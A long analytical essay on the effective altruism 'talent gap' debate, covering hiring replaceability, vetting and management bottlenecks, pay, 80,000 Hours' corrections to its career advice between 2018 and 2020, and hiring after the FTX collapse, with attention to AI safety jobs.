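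In 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), Wiblin argued that the value of another application depends on how ability is distributed among the applicants. Some readers had assumed that a large pool must already contain somebody just as good as them, so there was no point in applying. Each extra application is worth less to an employer than the one before, but the value could fall quickly or slowly.

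An invented example shows how the answer can flip. In the first version, applicants' output follows a bell curve with an average of 100, and about two thirds produce between 85 and 115. In the second, output follows a log-normal distribution. The median is also 100, but the best applicants are far ahead of the rest. Someone who beats 84 per cent of the other applicants produces 2.7 times the median, and someone who beats 98 per cent produces 7.4 times. The table gives the typical lead of the best applicant over the second best.

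| Number of applicants | Lead with a bell curve | Lead with the log-normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 240 |
| 200 | 5 | 440 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 740 |

With a bell curve, the best applicant's lead over the runner-up shrinks as more people apply. If the best of 200 applicants withdraws, the employer loses less than 4 per cent of the output it would have had, so that person is almost fully replaceable. With the log-normal distribution, the lead grows, and the employer loses 28 per cent of that output if the best of 200 withdraws.

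Todd thought ability in these fields was closer to the second shape. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the best candidate might plausibly have twice as much impact as the marginal one, in which case replaceability would at worst halve the value of taking the job. The invented example gives a similar figure for an employer with five vacancies, since the best of 200 applicants produces a little over twice as much as the sixth, who is next in line. With only one vacancy, the best applicant produces 39 per cent more than the runner-up.

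These results depend heavily on how widely performance varies. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* pointed out that a log-normal distribution with low variance is practically indistinguishable from a bell curve. If an applicant who beat 84 per cent of the others produced only 16 per cent more than the median, the best of 200 would produce 5 per cent more than the runner-up.

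Employers also have to identify the best applicant. If their assessments have a correlation of 0.5 with how well people turn out, measured on the logarithmic scale, the top scorer's typical lead over the runner-up in the original log-normal example falls from 39 to 18 per cent. Muehlhauser's doubts about his own work tests suggest that real assessments of research ability were far from perfect, so a rejected runner-up may often have been as good as the person who got the job. In a 2024 survey, employers estimated the dollar value of the gap between their first and second choices.

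### Too few people to assess applicants and projects

An employer with 30 suitable people among 200 applicants still has to identify them. Suppose its work test passes 80 per cent of suitable people and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones. It will pass 24 suitable applicants and 34 unsuitable ones. If only two of the 200 were suitable, it would pass one or two of them and about 40 unsuitable applicants. In both cases the employer has a long list of people who did well on the test, and it cannot tell from the list whether it faces a shortage or a surplus.

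The next step is usually a trial or a long interview, which takes up senior staff's time. About two in five people on the first list are suitable, compared with about one in 25 on the second. An employer might reasonably give up on the second list and hire somebody it already knows. A commenter on *Your goal isn't really to get a job* argued that one candidate known to be very good can be worth more to an employer than several who may be better but whose skills are extremely hard to verify, because the employer can hire the first.

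Alfrink (2019), in *EA is vetting-constrained*, thought the worst delays came at an earlier stage, when funders decide which new organisations should exist. Vetting means judging whether a person or project is good enough to hire or fund. The movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of talented people, and Alfrink estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could use that money to employ those people. He knew at least five founders in that position. So either funders thought the projects were not good enough, or they had too few staff to find out and fell back on safe choices.

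Alfrink suspected a mixture of the two, and his evidence for the second was anecdotal. One project asked why a funder had rejected it and learned that the funder lacked the expertise to evaluate it and relied on references instead. Another approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which put off its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. Alfrink was involved with projects that might need money from the funders he was criticising, so he first published the post anonymously. His involvement gave him direct knowledge of the problem but also an interest in the conclusion.

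Two funders replied. One was Denise Melchin, who was looking for a job while helping to run the EA Meta Fund, which paid for projects that support the movement itself. The fund had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent more time on each. It funded about a quarter of them, and roughly half were clearly below its standard. When she looked further into the borderline quarter, she usually confirmed her first impression. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 applications per round. This is strong evidence against a shortage of vetting capacity there, but the fund did not specialise in AI safety.

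Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote the other reply. She thought Alfrink was roughly right but that vetting was not exactly the problem. Open Philanthropy had already made the easier grants, she said, and the remaining projects often had a vague idea, an inexperienced team or a plan that did not match their goals, so they needed advice as well as assessment. She suspected that lowering the standard would be bad for the world, but did not explain why.

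AI safety may be a harder case. Another commenter, who was designing a system for reviewing proposals, wrote that a grantmaker often cannot judge a project on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) without asking an expert. Few people have the standing to give a final opinion, and they are busy with their own research. If so, more grantmakers would help less than Alfrink hoped. Someone else disagreed, arguing that venture capitalists fund companies without being leading experts in the technology and mostly judge the founders. That approach is riskier in a field where, as Todd had argued in 2015, even the funder can't easily tell whether research is making progress.

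A shortage of vetting would leave good people without jobs even if the movement had plenty of money to hire them. AI safety funders could test this most directly by reporting what share of proposals they reject because they think they're bad, and what share they reject because they can't tell whether they're good.

### Too few managers and too little ready-made work

An employer that has found 30 suitable people may still have nothing for most of them to do. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy described this problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Teach for America, which places graduates in American schools, can use large numbers of talented people because it trains them all for one clearly defined job. Beckstead thought the effective altruism movement had no equivalent for its most valuable work; the closest thing it had was earning to give. He said the movement did not need 2,000 people working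 on AI strategy or technical AI safety.

In *What to do with people?*, Kulveit (2019) quoted Beckstead at length and tried to offer a solution. Kulveit imagined several hundred members who all had degrees from elite universities, thought analytically and worried about the long-term future, but had little experience of management, technical work or grantmaking. They all compared their options in the same way, so they all applied to be research analysts at Open Philanthropy. Meanwhile, other roles stayed empty and there was "always much more work than people".

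Kulveit thought part of the fault lay in the movement's habit of ranking options and telling everyone to take the best one. He wanted people to break large problems into smaller ones and hand them to groups that could work without constant supervision. For example, the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI, had written an extensive research agenda. He thought its core researchers should work on the top questions, while affiliates or participants in AI Safety Camp could work on some of the others. Kulveit estimated that applicants for some EA jobs together spent years of work competing for them, and thought that time might be better spent planning such structures. His estimate is plausible, since 20 applicants spending 300 hours each would add up to three working years.

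Kulveit acknowledged that some important problems might not divide neatly. This objection is strongest in AI strategy, because the questions Carrick Flynn had described in 2017 were tangled together. Technical safety was further along in some respects, since it already had academic posts and lab jobs, but a newcomer still needed a supervisor.

A shortage of supervisors would be enough to produce both a shortage of people and a surplus of applicants. If ten managers can each train one recruit a year, the field hires ten people a year whether 100 or 1,000 apply. More money wouldn't raise that number, but another manager would, which is why Todd said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that managers become more valuable as funding grows. By 2020 he thought the movement no longer lacked able junior people but was short of specialists and organisational capacity. He thought a new graduate might even find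 it a little harder to get a job than in 2016.

This account has better evidence than most of the others because employers themselves pointed to the problem in the 2019 survey of EA leaders, although most respondents did not work at AI safety organisations. The account also involves a talent gap, since employers did not hire more managers because few people could both manage and understand the field.

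A commenter on Kulveit's post disagreed that the movement lacked a use for large numbers of people, suggesting that earning to give could absorb almost anyone. Someone replied by asking how much more good work would follow if Open Philanthropy had another $1 billion, implying that little would change until there were better ways to spend the money. The same person added that earning to give makes less sense for some people, such as a philosophy researcher in Prague on £1,100 a month, than for others.

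### Hiring people one already knows

Ray Arnold, who worked on the discussion site LessWrong, thought that lack of skill was a smaller obstacle than most applicants believed. In *Dealing with Network Constraints (My Model of EA Careers)*, Arnold (2019) argued that new projects have neither the money nor the time for a long search, so the founders start working with people they know. Such a project needs someone to build a website, handle the taxes or sit on the board. A person of average competence can often do this, but the difficulty is meeting the founders in time.

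Arnold's main example was his own job. He joined LessWrong when its team had two members, who both already knew him well and had a decent idea of what he could do. The team then grew by about one person a year. He placed its members between the 60th and 90th percentile of overall competence, well below the top 1 per cent. He thought most EA organisations, including MIRI and AI Impacts, had begun in a similar way.

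Hiring through acquaintances is partly a way to vet people with little effort. A founder who has known someone for years knows more about them than any work test could show. But hiring this way also makes shortages and surpluses likely to occur together, because a founder may know nobody suitable while a suitable person in another city has never heard of the project.

The 2018 hiring rounds partly support Arnold. Open Philanthropy and the Effective Altruism Foundation both advertised openly and still found their best candidates mostly through existing networks. But those networks may have contained most of the people who wanted such jobs, so this doesn't show that connections got the candidates hired. Access to the network also wasn't enough to get a job, since the applicant who failed 20 times was already well connected.

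Arnold said his route could not handle thousands of newcomers. He guessed that between 5 and 30 organisations hired between 5 and 100 people a year. Following the route might also require having savings, accepting low pay and moving to a city where the movement was concentrated. People without money or family support would be at a disadvantage. A fair test would compare equally skilled applicants with and without contacts in the field, but nobody seems to have done this for AI safety.

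### Jobs that also provide status and belonging

The explanations so far concern employers. Milan Griffes, a former research analyst at GiveWell, asked instead why so many people wanted these jobs. A friend had told him that basic economics suggested cutting pay until fewer people applied, but Griffes was sure this would not work.

In *EA jobs provide scarce non-monetary goods*, Griffes (2019) suggested that applicants wanted more than a salary. A job at an EA organisation brought status within the movement. People treated Griffes noticeably differently after he started an entry-level job at GiveWell. Such a job could also give someone a sense of purpose, confidence that they were doing nearly as much good as they could, and membership of an admired group. Employers could not easily take these benefits away, and mostly would not want to, so Griffes expected competition for the jobs to stay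 fierce.

Griffes labelled the post as a hypothesis and offered no data, but his idea can be tested. If status attracts applicants, prestigious organisations should attract more of them than obscure ones that offer similar work and pay. Griffes thought this was already visible, and invited readers to compare the demand for jobs at Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours with the demand at New Incentives, a health charity. The assistant's job at the Center for Human-Compatible AI that seemed to attract very few candidates in 2018 may be another example. But well-known organisations also advertise more widely, so the number of applicants alone would not show whether status or publicity attracted them.

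Griffes' account explains the surplus but not the shortage. People who apply in order to belong may have none of the skills an employer lacks, but their applications still lower its acceptance rate. In AI safety the effect probably varied by employer, since a research job at DeepMind was well paid, at a famous company, and would also have attracted people outside the movement.

### Whether employers simply paid too little

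Faced with a shortage of workers, an economist would first ask whether the pay is high enough. Vipul Naik raised this question in an essay that Effective Altruism Concepts lists as further reading. If an organisation would turn down a large donation in order to hire an outstanding person, Naik asked, why doesn't it offer that person more money?

Naik considered several reasons why an organisation short of people might not raise pay. It might not have the cash, but then it is short of money. The right people might be very rare, but outsiders decide whether to apply partly based on what an employer usually pays, so the best ones may never come forward. If nobody suitable exists at any price, the organisation is wishing for something impossible. Naik found it more plausible that an altruistic employer might see a demand for high pay as a bad sign. Large differences in pay could also damage morale,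 and donors might object to high salaries even where they were worth it.

Behar developed the objection in May 2019 using supply and demand. He proposed that an organisation should count as talent-constrained only if it struggles to get the people it needs *despite offering competitive compensation*. An employer that struggles to hire while paying well below the market is offering too little. Behar worked for an EA charity and acknowledged that he stood to gain if the movement paid more.

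His framework also explains why the same salary could attract too many junior applicants and too few senior ones. A new graduate gives up little by taking a modest salary, usually has no children or mortgage, and may value the status and sense of belonging that Griffes described. An experienced manager or machine learning researcher might give up hundreds of thousands of dollars. In a hypothetical case where good candidates for an important post could earn $75,000 at another nonprofit or $150,000 at a company, Behar would offer about $100,000. That is far more than people committed to nonprofit work would expect, and it might also win over some who were undecided.

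80,000 Hours agreed that employers should seriously consider higher pay for posts they could not fill, but it gave two reasons why this might help less than hoped. One was fairness to existing staff. If an organisation with ten employees on $60,000 each has to offer 10 per cent more to attract an eleventh, and raises everyone's pay to match, its salary bill goes from $600,000 to $726,000. The new employee then costs $126,000, about twice the old salary. If the rise needed is 50 per cent, the cost is $390,000. About a third of respondents to the 2017 survey mentioned the danger of resentment among existing staff.

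An employer could avoid most of this cost by paying specialists on a separate scale, as many companies do. Todd said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that other staff would find it unfair if an organisation paid a new person three times as much as everyone else, and that universities usually had fixed pay scales. FHI, as part of Oxford, could not simply match an offer from a technology company.

The other reason was that suitable people might not respond much to pay. Todd thought the people who cared most about doing good tended to care least about money, so a large pay rise would bring in only somewhat better applicants. A commenter on Behar's framework wrote that if people want a job for its mission or prestige, they may apply in the same numbers at 60 per cent of the market salary as at 90 per cent.

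Behar replied that this was true of one group of people. Others might be equally able and committed but have student loans to repay or children or parents to support, and the difference between 60 and 90 per cent could decide whether they applied. Low pay therefore selected for people who could afford it as well as for committed people. The commenter from an EA organisation added that it might select for weaker candidates, who have fewer alternatives.

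Part of the disagreement was about how low salaries were. Behar had quoted an 80,000 Hours page that put starting salaries in the United States at about $50,000. Someone from 80,000 Hours replied that the page was out of date and that the most competitive EA organisations in expensive cities now paid entry-level staff $50,000 to $80,000, at least as much as comparable nonprofits. Behar accepted that there might be no gap in entry-level jobs, but still expected low pay to cause shortages in senior ones.

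Higher pay would not help the applicants whom employers were already turning away. The commenter from an EA organisation noted that, for posts with many applicants, the economic argument suggests employers could cut salaries. If Behar is right, the movement needed to pay experienced specialists more but could have left junior salaries unchanged.

For AI safety, the evidence on pay is mixed. A MIRI recruiter said in 2015 that its salaries were well below those in industry, which fits Naik's objection. But Todd's examples of employers with money to spare included DeepMind and OpenAI, which could pay much more than a charity. If they too struggled to find safety researchers, low pay can't fully explain the shortage. However, nobody in this debate published the vacancies or the salaries offered.

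Behar proposed a survey to settle the question. It would ask employers how hard it was to fill junior and senior posts, and how their pay compared with what their staff could earn at other EA organisations, at other nonprofits and on the open market. If underpayment was the cause, the employers closest to market pay should have had the least trouble hiring. A commenter liked the idea but doubted that employers could answer accurately, because many had never paid for salary data and some of their staff had only ever worked at nonprofits.

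## What career advisers admitted and changed, 2018 to 2020

In October 2018, during the argument over the value of recent hires, 80,000 Hours admitted that it had written too little about how slowly organisations take on staff. On 12 November, it published *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, in which Benjamin Todd listed nine misconceptions about the term, which the organisation had promoted since 2015. He wrote that the confusion was "partly our fault" and that the list was still "pretty rough".

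| Misconception | Todd's answer |
|---|---|
| A field can be short of talent in general | It is short of people with particular skills |
| A field either has a shortage or does not | Most fields could use more of many things, so donations usually still help |
| An organisation that is short of people has enough money | It can be short of both, or of neither |
| The movement as a whole has one main shortage | Each problem has its own, and global health needs money more than work on global catastrophes does |
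| The shortage is at EA organisations | Universities, governments and companies could take far more people |
| An employer that prizes its last hire must want to hire again | Hiring is slow, costly and risky |
| A shortage makes it easy to get a job | Employers are usually short of people because the skills they want are rare |
| Higher salaries would end the shortage | They may help, but often less than people expect |
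| The shortage will last | It can change within a couple of years |

For AI, Todd replaced the general claim with his four profiles, from machine learning researchers who understand safety to policy experts suited to government. He also listed eight things a field might lack, including money, new ideas, political influence and good management, but not talent. He objected to the word "talent" partly because it makes rejected applicants sound untalented, when they may be very able and lack only an unusual combination of skills.

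80,000 Hours kept one definition of "talent-constrained" for occasional use. An organisation is talent-constrained in this sense if someone who could get a fairly important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. Todd advised people who meant this to say it in full, and in a footnote he pointed out a flaw in the definition. Suppose two organisations each need someone whose work would be worth $200,000 a year. The first wants a chief operating officer, who could donate $250,000 a year from a job in business. The second wants a community organiser, who could donate $10,000. Only the second counts as talent-constrained, although both need their recruit equally.

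Todd thought any attempt would most likely fail, because a typical application process accepts only 1 to 10 per cent of applicants and some posts now drew more good candidates than employers could tell apart. He wrote, "Probably don't quit your job or bet the farm," and advised readers to test their fit with small steps, such as talking to a few people or sending an application, and to keep a good backup plan.

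He also raised a problem that better wording cannot solve. Employers usually report what they need over the next year or so, but people deciding what to train in need to know what a field will lack over the next 5 to 20 years.

### What Todd did not take back

Todd still believed that many of the problems 80,000 Hours ranked highest were "highly constrained by specific skill sets", and he gave AI safety as his example. Large funders, especially Open Philanthropy, had entered these fields from 2014 onwards. Demand for people to fill certain key posts had jumped, and the supply of qualified people had not kept up. He thought this shortage persisted in late 2018.

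He therefore still thought that people who might be able to fill such a post should try for one first, and he rarely thought they should put earning to give ahead of it. For people whose skills did not match, he continued to recommend earning to give or building career capital (the skills, contacts and credentials that help later in a career).

So the advice stayed the same for anyone who fitted one of the four profiles. A recent graduate would have found it hard to tell whether they did. Few people could judge at 22 whether they would one day do field-defining research, and Todd did not say how many AI safety jobs were vacant or what successful candidates had done before.

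### The applicant who had heard the older message

About three months after the correction, *After one year of applying for EA jobs* described 20 applications without an offer. The applicant explained in the comments that they had thought EA organisations were desperate for people. The applications covered the twelve months up to February 2019, and about nine of those months had passed before Todd's article came out, so the account is better evidence of how strong the older message was than of how readers took the new one.

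One commenter had found it frustrating to apply for 80,000 Hours' one-to-one coaching, and worried that many promising people would be left "wandering in the dark". Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours replied, stressing that he did not speak for the whole team. He said he was sorry to hear this, explained that the organisation could work with only a small fraction of applicants, and apologised if it had communicated this badly. He understood that the situation might be particularly frustrating after so much talk of talent gaps.

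A coach could have told individual readers how the message applied to them, but most readers had only the website, where the old pages were still up.

In March 2019, *The career and the community* called "talent-constrained" a "very misleading phrase". It said the phrase had left talented people, particularly recent graduates without work experience, unable to find EA jobs and disillusioned with the movement. The phrase may have increased the number of applicants, and it certainly affected what some of them expected, but it cannot have reduced the number of jobs.

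### Warnings on the old pages

On 16 April 2019, a contractor due to join 80,000 Hours that September wrote a forum post about how the organisation's advice might have contributed to these frustrations. The opinions were the contractor's own, though Lempel and Robert Wiblin had commented on a draft. The contractor wrote that Todd's clarifications came only after the confusion was widespread and had not helped as much as 80,000 Hours might have hoped.

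The contractor thought 80,000 Hours gave EA organisations too much space in its articles, coaching and job board because its small staff knew them best. The staff would rarely miss a vacancy at an EA organisation, but they never heard about many good jobs elsewhere. A job might therefore be missing from the site only because nobody had looked into it. The contractor advised readers to work out which of their own options was best instead of imagining one list of the world's best careers, since most jobs on such a list are closed to any given person.

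A commenter replied that 80,000 Hours tended to publish a correction but leave the page that had caused the misunderstanding online, sometimes without a warning on it. For example, the site still linked to Todd's 2015 post from a research overview marked "start here", while the corrections were hard to find among its old blog posts.

Wiblin replied that the 2015 post opened with a disclaimer linking to the new article. A colleague then explained that they had added the disclaimer that same day, after reading the complaint, and that Wiblin had probably not realised it was new. Wiblin edited his reply. The original post had therefore carried no warning for about five months after 80,000 Hours published the correction. 80,000 Hours now tells readers that it added the notice because the page "may be misleading" without the later clarifications. It added the same notice to the survey articles.

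The commenter also thought Todd's new article largely contradicted the old one. Wiblin called this an exaggeration and said only the emphasis had shifted. He had a point about the definition of the talent gap, since Todd had specified a type of talent in 2015. The commenter had a stronger case on the forecast, because Todd had expected a growing shortage of people for direct work and was now describing heavy competition for jobs.

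The two also disagreed about what to do with outdated pages. Wiblin preferred adding disclaimers to deleting them, and said that reviewing old pages took time away from writing new ones. The commenter saw little reason to keep pages that 80,000 Hours no longer endorsed, since anyone could find them in a web archive.

The commenter made a more serious charge, that 80,000 Hours did not take enough responsibility for the people who followed its advice. Someone might spend five to ten years preparing for an operations job at an EA organisation, the commenter argued, then find the field full and be worse off than if they had never read the advice. Another participant argued that most of the advice would still be useful if a field filled up. Someone who trained for government work on AI policy, for example, could move to a think tank. The commenter replied that operations staff would have fewer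 good alternatives. In response, 80,000 Hours said that it took its responsibility to users seriously but did not expect to reach agreement on the details.

### The entry on the "Our mistakes" page

80,000 Hours kept a public list of its errors, *Our mistakes*, arranged by annual review and last updated in early 2023. The section for the 2018 review has a two-sentence entry on this episode, under "Smaller mistakes and issues". One sentence is "We contributed to confusion in the community by using the term 'talent gaps'." The other directs readers to Todd's article and its proposed solution, which was to talk about specific skills. The entry does not mention rejected applicants or the old pages.

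In the same review, 80,000 Hours wrote that it should have been more sceptical of its employer survey, especially of the dollar values employers put on recent hires. It did not think this changed its core advice, but it planned to rely less on the figures.

The review also helps to explain why old pages had no warnings. The site had hundreds of old pages, and the equivalent of two full-time staff worked on content, with about half of that time going to the podcast. 80,000 Hours planned to add an automatic warning to old articles, which staff would have to switch off if an article was still accurate.

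In December 2019, the organisation added that it had not made clear enough that there were high-impact jobs outside EA organisations. It had noticed the year before that people in the movement focused too much on EA employers, given how few positions those employers had, and thought its own miscommunication might be part of the reason. It had written one post about this, but now thought it should have written several short ones and discussed the subject on its podcast. It had since recorded such episodes and expanded its job board, almost entirely with jobs outside EA organisations. The larger job board was probably the most useful change for job seekers, because it gave them more places to apply.

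### Todd's restatement in November 2020

Two years after the article on misconceptions, Todd returned to the subject on the 80,000 Hours podcast with his colleague Arden Koehler. He said "we should probably stop using the word talent constraints" and instead talk about the particular kinds of people each problem lacked. He said many of the problems 80,000 Hours highlighted, such as technical AI safety research, lacked specialists who cared unusually strongly about the issue, rather than young generalists. Wiblin told listeners in the introduction that Todd's remarks were not official positions.

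Todd divided the movement's history into three stages. In the early years, around 2012, it lacked money. When 80,000 Hours started, it paid its staff about £15,000 a year, so an extra $100,000 could have covered four salaries. After Open Philanthropy and other wealthy donors arrived, the movement lacked able people in general, including junior ones. In the third stage, which he saw in 2020, it lacked specialists and organisational capacity.

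Todd guessed that the number of committed members had grown by about 30 per cent a year since 2016, nearly tripling in four years. Funding had grown too, but probably more slowly, so there was less unspent money per person than before. He warned that the data on both were poor. His estimate also covers the whole movement and does not show how many people could do AI safety research.

Todd inferred from the same acceptance rates as in 2018 that an average candidate needs to pursue 10 to 100 positions to have a high chance of getting one. If applications are independent, 10 applications at a 10 per cent acceptance rate give about a two in three chance of an offer, as do 100 at 1 per cent. A 90 per cent chance requires 22 applications at the higher rate and 230 at the lower one.

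EA organisations had only 20 to 40 openings a year, so an applicant who looked nowhere else could not have made that many applications. Todd recalled that 76 per cent of the movement's most engaged members, a group of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 people, wanted to work at an EA nonprofit. That is at least 760 people, and at 40 openings a year it would take 19 years to place them all. Some already had such jobs, and the organisations were growing, but Todd still considerably understated the shortage when he said there were "not quite enough jobs".

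He therefore recommended a real backup plan. Some people told 80,000 Hours that they had applied for three very competitive jobs and had a fallback, but the fallback was just as competitive.

### Wording, audience and substance

The mistake 80,000 Hours admitted most readily was its poor choice of words. Koehler promised to try to stop saying "talent constraint", but both Koehler and Todd used the term again later in the same conversation.

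The advisers also misjudged their audience. The contractor explained in April 2019 that 80,000 Hours had pushed direct work so hard because many outsiders thought effective altruism was only about earning to give. People who seldom read about the movement needed that correction, but loyal readers saw it repeatedly, and some concluded that earning to give was a bad choice for almost everyone. 80,000 Hours had also begun to write more for mid-career readers, while students and recent graduates kept reading. The commenter on the contractor's post suggested that telling readers whom each page was for might have helped. The contractor doubted that 80,000 Hours would want such labels, because it is hard to know in advance who will find a page useful.

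It is harder to tell whether the advice was also wrong in substance, partly because Todd's two accounts do not quite agree. In 2018 he wrote that problems are rarely short of talent in general, but in 2020 he said that the movement had been short of able people in general a few years earlier. If his later account is right, readers of the 2015 post had not entirely misunderstood it, because the shortage was real for a while and 80,000 Hours was slow to tell them that it had ended for generalists. The crowded positions that Todd mentioned in 2018 fit this account.

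80,000 Hours' own hiring also complicates the claim that employers need specific skills. In late 2019 and early 2020, it searched twice for someone to help run its internal systems and hired nobody. It later decided that it had focused too narrowly on experience as an office manager or personal assistant. It then looked for people who were unusually capable and committed to its mission, and hired someone in September 2020. This was one support role, and an AI safety lab could not fill a research post in the same way. But for some jobs at EA organisations, general ability mattered more to employers than the correction implied.

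The clearest substantive error in advice about AI safety research was about how good a candidate had to be. In early 2018, some leading people in the field told 80,000 Hours that researchers should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours later put the threshold at the top ten in its published career review, but remained unsure which was right. Some of the people it had advised in 2017 were still following older recommendations, and it was not confident enough in the new ones to tell them to switch. It was reassured that graduate study in machine learning also prepares people for AI policy, engineering and earning to give.

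Todd claimed in 2020 that anyone above a certain level of skill could usually get a job in AI safety. This may well have been true, but students could not plan around it without knowing what level they needed, and the advisers had not managed to find out.

### The danger of discouraging good candidates

80,000 Hours had a reasonable defence for not telling people that the jobs were out of reach. In October 2018, its staff raised the worry that good candidates sometimes rule themselves out, and Todd's article that year repeated it. In 2020, he said its advisers often spoke to people who had been sure they could never get a particular job, but then applied, got it and did very well.

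He also argued that a round of applications may take months, but a successful one leads to several years of work. If an application takes 15 hours and has a 5 per cent chance of success, applicants spend a total of 300 hours for each offer, while a three-year job involves about 5,000 hours of work. On these figures, it makes sense for applicants as a group to keep trying, but for every person who gets an offer, 19 others spend 15 hours without getting one. The argument supports applying to EA organisations, but not applying only to them.

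In early 2020, an 80,000 Hours staff member informally polled several highly engaged effective altruists. They thought the organisation valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times as much as its staff really did. 80,000 Hours considered announcing that most effective altruists should not work on AI. It decided against this because a similar earlier post, about earning to give, had made a much stronger impression than the organisation intended, and because AI safety was still its top priority. Instead, it gave more prominence to other problems.

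Discouraged and overconfident applicants alike need to know what employers look for before they can judge their chances. A commenter on the forum copy of the 2018 article suggested to 80,000 Hours that employers who had reviewed hundreds of applications should publish what set the best ones apart, and which skills were common or rare among applicants. This would have helped good candidates see that they were good, and helped others look elsewhere sooner. A commenter also predicted that organisations would be reluctant to publish their ratios of applicants to hires, because this might put people off applying.

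## Funding growth, the FTX collapse and hiring, 2021 to 2024

In 2015 Todd forecast that money for the movement's causes would keep growing faster than the number of people. By about 2019 he had begun to doubt this, because no new donor on the scale of Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, had appeared, and he thought the number of people might be catching up. A boom in technology shares and cryptocurrencies then changed his mind again. He estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, up from about $10 billion in 2015.

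Nearly half of this belonged to Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Good Ventures. Sam Bankman-Fried and the other founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that did not exist in 2015, held another $16.5 billion. Todd made most of these estimates off the top of his head and thought the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. He also warned that FTX could lose 80 per cent of its value in a crash.

### How much of the forecast depended on FTX

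Todd estimated that there were about 7,400 active members in 2021. For 2015 he used 2,500, in an example whose numbers he called "semi-made-up". Dividing the committed money by these figures gives the amount per member, with and without FTX.

| | 2015 | 2021 | 2021 without FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed funds | $10 billion | $46.1 billion | $29.6 billion |
| Active members | 2,500 | 7,400 | 7,400 |
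| Committed funds per member | $4.0 million | $6.2 million | $4.0 million |

On these rough numbers, FTX accounts for the whole increase in money per person. Excluding FTX, funds and members both roughly tripled, so money per person in 2021 was about the same as when Todd made his forecast.

Donors' spending also grew more slowly than their wealth. Todd estimated that the movement spent about $160 million in 2015 and $420 million a year by early 2020, or about $65,000 per active member at both dates. Open Philanthropy had raised its grants to $200–300 million a year by 2017, but then held them steady for several years while it assessed its progress and hired staff. Salaries come out of what donors spend, so donors' greater wealth would have made little difference to someone looking for a job in 2020.

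All these figures cover the whole movement. Todd's impression was that money for long-term causes, which include AI safety, had grown faster than money for global health. But according to a footnote in *Is effective altruism growing?*, donors took longer to spend money on AI safety than on preventing pandemics because AI safety, unlike biosecurity, did not already have a community of researchers to fund.

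Todd thought the movement now most lacked people who could devise large projects, run them or judge whether to fund them. This shortage also limited the number of junior jobs, because somebody has to start and manage a project before it can employ a research assistant. He counted 40 suitable junior and supporting posts advertised over two months in the problem areas 80,000 Hours ranked highest, or about 240 a year. Perhaps 1,000 active members were early in their careers and looking for such jobs, so there were about four job seekers for each opening at a time when the movement had more money than ever.

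He still typically preferred one more person in such a post to another donor giving between $400,000 and $4 million a year. This comparison resembles the survey figures that had misled readers in 2018, but in the same article he also gave the number of openings and advised everyone to have a backup plan.

In 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, a talk from before the collapse of FTX, Todd said he had probably made a mistake by calling the surplus of money a "funding overhang". Plenty of money was available for projects that met the funders' standard, but that standard was still high. By the summer of 2022 he had written a post called "Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'", according to the newsletter *Monthly Overload of EA* (2022). It was the second phrase about money and people that he had asked the movement to drop. The same newsletter reports that GiveWell no longer expected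 to have enough money for all the cost-effective opportunities it would find, so money was already getting tighter in global health.

### What disappeared in November 2022

Forbes put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion in mid-2022, and *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* suggests that the movement's total funding peaked at close to $50 billion. In November FTX went bankrupt, and his share vanished. *The 3rd wave of EA is coming*, an optimistic forecast of the movement's growth, was updated that month with a note saying funding now looked "markedly weaker".

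AI safety probably lost more than most of the movement's other causes, because Bankman-Fried had said he would focus on organisations that safeguard the future. His foundation had begun funding such work through its Future Fund in 2022, so the collapse affected existing projects as well as planned ones.

But the field's largest funder was still giving on a large scale. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) estimated that Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy together gave away about $700 million a year. That was well above what Todd thought the entire movement was spending in early 2020, although the largest part went to global health. The loss therefore reduced the movement's expected spending over the following decades much more than it reduced the main funder's spending at the time.

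The effect of the FTX collapse on the number of AI safety jobs is hard to estimate. Some groups could not make hires they would have made with FTX money, but others started or expanded in 2023. Applicants and employers had also found competition for jobs fierce before the collapse.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism's 12 vacancies

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) nearly doubled its staff in 2021, when FTX was booming. It published data on 12 vacancies from January 2021 to April 2022, none of them for AI safety research. Seven were ordinary openings, for jobs such as product manager and events organiser. The other five were "expressions of interest", which let people apply for posts that CEA was not actively trying to fill. The average vacancy drew about 54 applicants. CEA made seven hires from the ordinary openings, including two from one opening and none from another, and no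 hires from the expressions of interest.

CEA reported that it had hired 2.4 per cent of the applicants for ordinary openings. A commenter divided seven hires by 7 × 54 applicants and got 1.85 per cent. The figures differed because CEA had left out the opening it didn't fill. Staff at first said the difference arose because they had averaged across applicants, which gave a vacancy with 100 applicants ten times the weight of one with ten, but that method gives the same answer as dividing all the hires by all the applicants. Staff then agreed that 1.85 per cent was more useful to applicants, because it is the chance of being hired at all, while 2.4 per cent is the chance when the employer finds somebody good enough.

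For the two percentages to be consistent, the omitted vacancy must have had roughly 80 to 90 applicants, more than average, and CEA hired none of them.

The two sides also disagreed about whether CEA was unusually selective. CEA had compared its search for a product manager with data from Ashby, a recruiting platform used by technology companies. CEA hired one of 52 applicants, or about 2 per cent, while Ashby's customers hired about 4 per cent. The commenter thought offers were a better measure than hires. Ashby's customers made offers to 8 or 9 per cent of applicants, and about half of the people who received offers declined. Everyone who received an offer from CEA for an ordinary opening accepted it, which the commenter took as a sign that even the strongest candidates had few alternatives within the movement.

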